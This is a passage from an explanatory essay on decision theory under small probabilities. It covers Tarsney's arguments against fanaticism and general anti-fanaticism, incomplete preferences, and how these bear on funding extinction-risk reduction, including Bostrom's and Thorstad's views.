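On this scale too, the agent with bounded utility refuses only the step from P0 to P1. The tail discounter accepts that step, because the large loss falls in the ignored bottom quarter, and the step from P3 to P4, which gives up only the best quarter. It refuses the two steps in between. Neither agent has cyclic preferences or is fully anti-fanatical, but tail discounting does worse at the middling probabilities typical of voting and extinction.

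Tarsney credits Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel with making many of these points about small-probability discounting specifically. Cibinel argued that Nicolausian discounting can avoid fanaticism only by producing cyclic preferences. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argued that discounting does not undermine longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Tail discounting leaves the risk of extinction in the calculation if there is a meaningful chance of outcomes better than extinction and of outcomes worse than it.

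### Quantile discounting

To resist small shifts at every baseline, an agent has to ignore a small part of the distribution wherever two prospects differ, not only at the ends. Tarsney constructed a rule that does this, called quantile discounting. A quantile is a position in the ranking of outcomes from worst to best, so the 0.5 quantile is the median outcome. The agent compares two prospects position by position and prefers one if it is better over a large enough range of positions and worse over at most a small range, however much worse it is there.

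Raising the chance of a good future from 50 to 50.001 per cent changes the outcome over only 0.001 per cent of the positions. A sure improvement makes almost all the other positions slightly better, so the agent chooses it. The agent makes the same choice if the chance starts at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. This is full general anti-fanaticism, and Tarsney considers quantile discounting the most natural way to achieve it.

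This leads to a circle of preferences. Suppose the rule ignores a disadvantage over a quarter of the positions if there is an advantage over the other three quarters. The table above lists outcomes from worst to best, so one can compare the rows directly. P1 is worse than P0 only in the first position (1 against 5), P2 is worse than P1 only in the second (2 against 6), P3 is worse than P2 only in the third, and P4 is worse than P3 only in the fourth. The agent therefore prefers each prospect to the one before. But P0 is better than P4 in all four positions, so the agent also prefers P0 to P4.

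Each comparison leaves out a different quarter, so together the four leave out everything. Lundgren and Stefánsson made a similar objection in 2020, arguing that someone who consistently ignores small chances of catastrophe may make one almost inevitable in the long run.

### Leaving gaps in one's preferences

In 2023, Tarsney recommended a form of permissivism that allows incomplete preferences, where an agent neither prefers one of two prospects nor likes them equally. The usual sign of such a gap is that adding a small bonus to one prospect does not settle the choice. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn when one of them offers another $1,000 a year, whereas someone who liked them equally would choose the one with the raise.

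An agent with gaps in their preferences can often act like an anti-fanatic without choosing in a cycle. Suppose the agent starts with only one preference among the five prospects, for P0 over P4. Whenever they choose one prospect over another, they start to like it at least as much as the other, and they accept everything that follows by transitivity.

The agent holds P0 and is offered P1. Because there is a gap between them, the agent may trade, and afterwards likes P1 at least as much as P0. The agent can then trade P1 for P2 and P2 for P3, after which they like P3 at least as much as P2, P2 at least as much as P1, and P1 at least as much as P0. Since they prefer P0 to P4, they also prefer P3 to P4, so they refuse the last trade and avoid a sure loss.

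The result is consistent but strange. The agent began with 5 for certain and now has a 1/4 chance of 8 and a 3/4 chance of 3. With a billion states instead of four, the agent would have given up a sure thing for a one in a billion chance of something much better, and would almost certainly get something slightly worse. Anti-fanatics wanted to refuse this kind of gamble, but the agent is now committed to liking it at least as much as the sure thing. The agent's preferences also depend on the order of the offers, since an agent who started with P3 could have traded it for P4. Tarsney accepts that pushing the policy this far might be unreasonable, but does not think it is obviously irrational. The agent can also stop trading at any point.

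Like any permissivist view, this one does not make choosing the shift irrational. It also cannot permit someone to have general anti-fanatical preferences all at once, because the proof applies to anyone who has them.

### A dominance argument against gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) also argue against incompleteness in *Share the Sugar*, since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They consider the claim that two lives can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would still be if the artist got a small pay rise. A coin toss will determine the lives of two people, Ann and Ben.

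| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | artist | banker | artist with a pay rise | banker |
| Ben | banker | artist | artist | banker |

The argument has two main premises. Negative Dominance is the principle that one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Personal Good applies to lotteries in which each person has the same chance of existing. One such lottery is better overall than another if it gives everyone at least as high a chance of reaching each quality of life, and gives someone a higher chance.

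Ann and Ben each become an artist or a banker. Lottery 1 always produces one of each, while Lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. Ben has the same chances in both lotteries, but Ann's are better in Lottery 2, where she has an even chance of being a slightly better-paid artist. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is therefore better. But changing one person's life from artist to banker should make the whole outcome incomparable with what it was before, and Ann's pay rise is too small to change that. Every outcome of Lottery 2 is then incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better. The same argument works for groups of people, so it also counts against many views on which whole populations are incomparable.

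Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply is to reject Negative Dominance. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two artists, one of them with a pay rise, are better than one artist and one banker. If the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each. Either way, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, even if it is indeterminate which one. A defender of incompleteness can say that this is enough to make Lottery 2 better, and that Negative Dominance seemed plausible only because it resembles this weaker requirement.

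Others may prefer to keep Negative Dominance. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) had already constructed a consistent theory of incomplete preferences that satisfies it. The theory has to weaken Independence, the axiom that mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportions does not change how the two rank. It also has to reject some natural reasoning about averages. Suppose a gamble changes two things the agent cares about, either by +4 and −2 or by −2 and +4, with equal probability. The average change is +1 in each, but if neither result is better than no change, Negative Dominance forbids preferring the gamble to no change.

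The 2023 proposal needs gaps between prospects, not between outcomes, so the argument so far does not affect it. The outcomes in the five-prospect table run from 1 to 8, and it is clear which are better. But Tarsney and colleagues extend their argument to lotteries, showing that if there are no gaps between outcomes, there are also none between lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. The extension uses Personal Good, Stochastic Dominance, Transitivity and a principle called Substitution, according to which any large enough group of possible people could make up an equally good outcome.

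The five prospects fall within its scope. Suppose the numbers in the table count equally happy lives, and that more such lives are always better. Substitution lets us assume that no one exists in more than one state. P1 then involves 19 possible people (1 + 6 + 6 + 6), each with a 1/4 chance of existing. If we move all of them into the first state and leave the other three empty, each person still has a 1/4 chance of the same life, so the new lottery is exactly as good as P1 by Personal Good. Doing the same to P2 puts 18 people in the first state. Since 19 happy lives are better than 18, P1 is better than P2, and there is no gap between them.

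The totals for the five prospects are 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16, which rank them in the same order as expected value does. The same method turns one life for certain into 1,000 lives in one of 1,000 equally likely states, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,001 lives is better than one life for certain. On this view of value, the premises that close the gaps also imply fanaticism. Rejecting Negative Dominance does not avoid this result, because the extension does not use it. A defender of the 2023 proposal who accepts this ranking of outcomes has to reject one of the other premises, most plausibly Personal Good.

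There are reasons to reject Personal Good that have nothing to do with fanaticism. An egalitarian may prefer a coin toss that gives two people the same result to one that gives each of them a chance at a slightly better prize but always leaves one with nothing. Personal Good favours the unequal toss. It also causes problems when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which each person who might exist has a 2/3 chance of a good life if they do exist, but bad lives are certain to outnumber good ones by one. If every good life becomes bad and every bad life good, each person's chance of a good life falls to 1/3, but good lives are certain to outnumber bad ones. Personal Good favours the first lottery, even though it is certain to produce more bad lives than good. The philosopher Ralf Bader, who independently noticed the puzzle about artists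 and bankers, would give up Personal Good.

Tarsney and colleagues regard the case for completeness among lotteries as weaker than the case for completeness among outcomes, because it needs more assumptions. The argument for completeness among lotteries also concerns which lotteries are better overall, so it applies to an agent's preferences only if the agent ought to prefer the better lottery. A donor who wants to do the most good plausibly ought to. The argument does not apply in the same way to a person gambling with the length of their own life, because it works by moving different people between states and only one person's life is at stake.

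## Tarsney's 2026 book and the case for reducing extinction risk

Someone who rejects Personal Good can keep gaps in their preferences, but still needs an account of which preferences are rational. Tarsney offers one in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), a short book from Cambridge University Press. The book argues against both fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism, then discusses what this means for people who want to do as much good as possible.

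### Moving possible people between states

The book's main argument for fanaticism, the Argument from Anteriority, regroups possible people as in the earlier example, which turned one certain life into a 1 in 1,000 chance of many lives. Anteriority is the principle that an agent should be indifferent between two prospects if they give each possible person the same chance of each kind of life, including the same chance of never existing. The argument compares three prospects. The first gives a good outcome for certain. The second starts with a much worse outcome and adds a different group of happy people in each of 1,000 equally likely states. If the groups are large enough, the second prospect is better than the first in every state, so the agent should prefer it. The third prospect puts all 1,000 groups in the first state and leaves the much worse outcome in the others. Each added person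 still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same life, so by Anteriority the third prospect is just as good as the second. By Transitivity, the agent must then prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous happy population, with the much worse outcome otherwise, to the sure good. The same method works for any probability above zero.

The argument requires only that adding enough people with good enough lives can make any outcome better than any other. It does not assume that the value of a population is the sum of the value of its lives. Many theories meet this requirement, including some on which each extra life adds much less value than the one before.

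But Anteriority, like Personal Good, conflicts with the argument's other premises when a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. In a simple version of the problem, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. A good life adds 1 to the value of the world and a bad life subtracts 1.

| | Heads on first toss (1/2) | Heads on second toss (1/4) | Heads on third toss (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | good life | bad life | bad life |
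| Group of 2 | never exist | good lives | bad lives |
| Group of 4 | never exist | never exist | good lives |
| Total added | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The pattern continues with groups of 8, 16 and so on. The good lives always outnumber the bad ones by one, so the lottery is certain to improve the world. Swapping the good and bad lives produces a lottery that is certain to make the world worse. Yet each person has the same chances in both lotteries. The one person in the first group has an even chance of a good or a bad life, and each member of the second has a 1/4 chance of each. Anteriority therefore requires us to be indifferent between a certain gain and a certain loss.

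A defender can limit Anteriority to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the argument for fanaticism still works. Tarsney thinks the principle rests on a mistake, because it requires matching each person in one possible world with the same person in another, and he doubts that any such matching is substantial enough to matter morally.

He also gives a finite counterexample. A black hole will destroy life on Earth, and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. The first will work only if the universe is vast and almost certainly full of other civilisations. The second will work only if the universe is small and probably has no other intelligent life. Physicists consider the two theories equally likely, and the choice changes nobody's chances of any kind of life. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer the second ship, because it greatly reduces the risk of a universe without intelligent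 life. Someone who maximises expected total welfare would be indifferent, and could dismiss the preference as one more misleading intuition. But the example has some force against them, because the preference still seems sensible when none of the probabilities are small.

### A game better than any of its prizes

The book's case against fanaticism starts from versions of the St. Petersburg game. As with the lotteries in Russell's objection to reflection, a fanatic must prefer the game to any of its prizes. The first prize has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Each later prize is so good that a fanatic would rather have that chance of winning it, with something bad otherwise, than get the previous prize for certain.

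Tarsney turns this into a money pump with three tickets. A green ticket gives the first prize, the second, the third and so on, with the probabilities above. A blue ticket depends on a separate coin, and its prizes start from the second. A premium blue ticket depends on the same coin as the blue ticket, and its prizes start from the third.

An agent who takes the premium ticket will learn which prize it has won, and can then swap that prize for the green ticket. A fanatic will always swap, because the green ticket is better than any single prize. The fanatic foresees this, so it treats the premium ticket as if it were the green one and takes the ordinary blue ticket instead. Taking the blue ticket is certain to turn out worse than taking the premium ticket and keeping its prize.

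Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that rationality cannot guarantee protection against such losses when there are infinitely many possible prizes. One could go further and refuse to consider such games at all. That would remove the money pump, but it would also remove the conflict between the premises of the Argument from Anteriority. So the book's case against fanaticism depends heavily on taking infinite games seriously.

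If fanatical preferences are irrational, then Completeness, Transitivity and Stochastic Dominance are enough to imply the narrow version of anti-fanaticism. A rational agent must sometimes fail to prefer a long shot to a sure good, however great the prize. By Completeness, the agent likes the sure good at least as much. Lowering the probability of the prize a little makes the long shot strictly worse, so the agent must strictly prefer the sure good to any prize at that lower probability. Tarsney rejects Completeness, so he does not accept that rationality requires even narrow anti-fanaticism. The general version still leads to cyclic preferences.

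### A range of rational attitudes

The book's position, Constrained Permissivism, rules out only narrow fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism. It permits an agent to maximise expected utility with any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes, or to have incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

These limits allow very different utility functions. Utility could rise in exact proportion to value until the world contained an incomprehensibly large number of blissful billion-year lives, and only then level off, or it could be almost flat outside a narrow range of outcomes. But a rational agent can get closer to fanaticism than to general anti-fanaticism. It can rank any finite list of prospects exactly by their expected values, if those are finite, but it can't rank the five prospects in the proof as an anti-fanatic with a threshold of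 1/4 would.

The 2023 proof ruled out only general anti-fanaticism, and Tarsney recommended incomplete preferences as the alternative. In the book, he keeps that option, also allows bounded utility, and adds the ban on narrow fanaticism. He does not present this as a change of mind, but the money pump argument explains why he added the ban.

In the book, Tarsney also justifies an assumption of the 2023 proposal, that agents with gaps in their preferences avoid sure losses by coming to like whatever they chose at least as much as what they turned down. Tarsney treats preferences as intentions about future choices, and requires agents not to plan a choice that leads to a dominated prospect. Suppose someone with no preference between a career in art and a job in banking chooses art. This choice fills part of the gap in their preferences, because they must now intend not to give up art for the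 same banking job at lower pay, when they could have had that job at full pay.

### Bostrom's calculation and the charge of fanaticism

Longtermists often appeal to a calculation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Suppose humanity could have 10¹⁶ future lives if it avoids an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A population of one billion would produce that many over a billion years if each person lived for a century. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸, or one millionth of one percentage point, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ a cautious figure. If humanity settles most of the accessible universe and people can live in digital form, he estimates there could be 10⁵² lives. Reducing the risk by 10⁻³⁰ would then save 10²² lives in expectation.

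Tarsney's result removes a general ground for dismissing Bostrom's calculation. One could object that a 10⁻⁸ shift in probability is too small to outweigh saving a thousand people for certain, whatever the stakes. But as a principle for every baseline and every pair of outcomes, this objection is general anti-fanaticism, which Tarsney showed to be circular.

The argument does not show that anyone must act on the calculation. An agent only has to refuse one step in the table to avoid the circle, and that step may involve outcomes and probabilities very different from those of human extinction. For someone with bounded utility, whether to act on the calculation depends on how likely survival already is. They might also doubt that there will be 10¹⁶ future lives.

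Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill answered the charge of fanaticism differently in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They observed that theories designed to avoid fanaticism also have implausible consequences, and argued that the relevant probabilities are not extreme when a whole society is choosing. Nobody thinks it fanatical to take precautions against a one in a million risk of death, and Greaves and MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending could reduce existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. They acknowledged that the case is less clear for individuals, because at the same rate a $10,000 donation would reduce the risk by only 1 in 10 billion.

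Barrett disagrees and thinks people can keep their common-sense attitude to such chances. Just as classical mechanics fails for very small masses and very high speeds, a theory of choice that works in ordinary cases may fail at the extremes. One objection is that moderate theories face a continuum argument and violate principles of consistency. Barrett replies that some of these problems affect only the less plausible moderate theories, and that fanatics share the rest. The example of the three tickets supports the last point, because the fanatic in it chooses inconsistently over time.

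The circle of preferences does not refute Barrett, who only rejects fanaticism. Barrett concludes that people need not worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. But a donor who wants to dismiss every tiny shift in the chance of an enormous value needs a stronger claim, and the circle of preferences shows that this claim fails.

### Thorstad's doubts about the stakes

Even someone who maximises expected value needs evidence that reducing extinction risk is worth the money. Tarsney starts from deliberately low estimates. The first is that the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent, the median answer from a group of forecasters with good records. The others are that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology and that $250 billion could cut the biotechnology risk by 1 per cent of its level. If every dollar is equally effective, each one reduces the risk of extinction by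 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, this saves four lives per dollar in expectation, whereas the best public health charities save one life for about $3,500.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like this overestimate the stakes. His Bio(un)ethical interview, *#18 David Thorstad*, covers three of his objections: longtermists ignore the background risk in later centuries, confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future, and make doubtful assumptions about population.

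The case for reducing extinction risk depends heavily on background risk. If every later century also carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries after surviving this one. At ten billion lives per century, that is roughly 10¹² lives, not 10¹⁷. A donor would then save one life per $25,000 in expectation and do better by giving to public health. For an even chance of lasting another ten million centuries, humanity would have to bring the risk below one in ten million per century. Pessimism about the present can therefore weaken the case for reducing extinction risk, since someone who thinks the risk is one in six per century and will never fall should expect only five more centuries.

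The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is unusually high but could fall permanently once people are wiser and have settled other planets. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 0.1 per cent, and notes that a tiny probability would be enough. A one in a billion billion chance of 10⁵² lives is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation. Richard Yetter-Chappell similarly argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

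In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that people assign such probabilities to strong and initially implausible claims without providing substantial new evidence. This is a fair criticism of an argument that consists only of choosing a modest-sounding number, but it is less damaging to Tarsney, who also cites theoretical arguments that the risk could fall. Those arguments would still have to show more than that the hypothesis is possible, and the chance of an enormously good future must also outweigh any comparable chance of an enormously bad one.

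### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

The book's last argument is for people who do not maximise expected value, and it relies on the same effect as the Egyptology argument. Tarsney assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all lives, counted impartially, and that rational agents respect Stochastic Dominance. Real agents are very uncertain about lives they cannot affect, such as those of past animals and distant aliens. If this background uncertainty is wide enough and its tails do not thin out too quickly, the option with the higher expected value often becomes stochastically dominant. Every theory that respects Stochastic Dominance then requires choosing that option, including bounded utility and the better forms of tail discounting.

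The effect is much stronger for ordinary gambles than for long shots. Suppose the value of everything unaffected by a choice follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. Suppose also that this value has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its mean. The agent can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving some people.

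| Lives the gamble might save | Chance needed for a positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

The two standards are nearly the same for the first gamble. The second gamble has to be more than ten times as likely to succeed before Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to take it.

A long shot at an astronomically good future dominates saving a few lives for certain if its probability is greater than roughly the number of lives saved for certain divided by the interquartile range of the background (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles). If the sure option saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is 10⁹ lives, the threshold is about 10⁻⁸. Once the prize is much larger than the interquartile range, increasing it further hardly changes the threshold.

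About 10¹¹ humans have lived, and uncertainty about their number and welfare already amounts to billions of lives. Tarsney then adds other vertebrates, weighting each at a small fraction of a human, and treats 10¹⁴ lives as a safe lower bound for the interquartile range. A donor with $3,500 could save one life for certain, so the long shot needs a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴.

Tarsney compares the cautious estimate above with a more optimistic one, in which spending $100 billion would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. He also assumes at least a 1 in 100 chance that humanity will achieve most of its potential if it survives the century.

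| Estimate | Reduction in extinction risk for $3,500 | Chance of securing an astronomically good future |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Optimistic | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The optimistic estimate exceeds the threshold, but the cautious one does not. Tarsney thinks the long shot probably does dominate, since giving the optimistic estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right yields a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If so, most of the cautious theories give the same verdict as expected value here, and Barrett's moderate donor should also fund work on extinction risk if they accept Stochastic Dominance and the impartial sum of lives.

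But this argument is more vulnerable to Thorstad's doubts than Bostrom's calculation. In an expected value calculation, a larger payoff can make up for a lower probability, but here the size of the payoff hardly matters. If the chance of a great future after surviving this century is 1 in 10,000, the optimistic estimate only just passes the threshold, and a 1 per cent chance that it is right is no longer enough. A one in a billion billion chance of 10⁵² lives would make no practical difference. A wider background would lower the threshold again, so the result depends on several quantities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

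The same threshold protects cautious agents from some extreme demands. Anyone might be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could end humanity. With 10⁵² lives at stake, maximising expected value might require a person to wear full protective equipment to work and never eat in a restaurant. The chance that these precautions would prevent extinction is probably too small, relative to the burden they impose, for Stochastic Dominance to require them, so a permissivist may choose not to take them.
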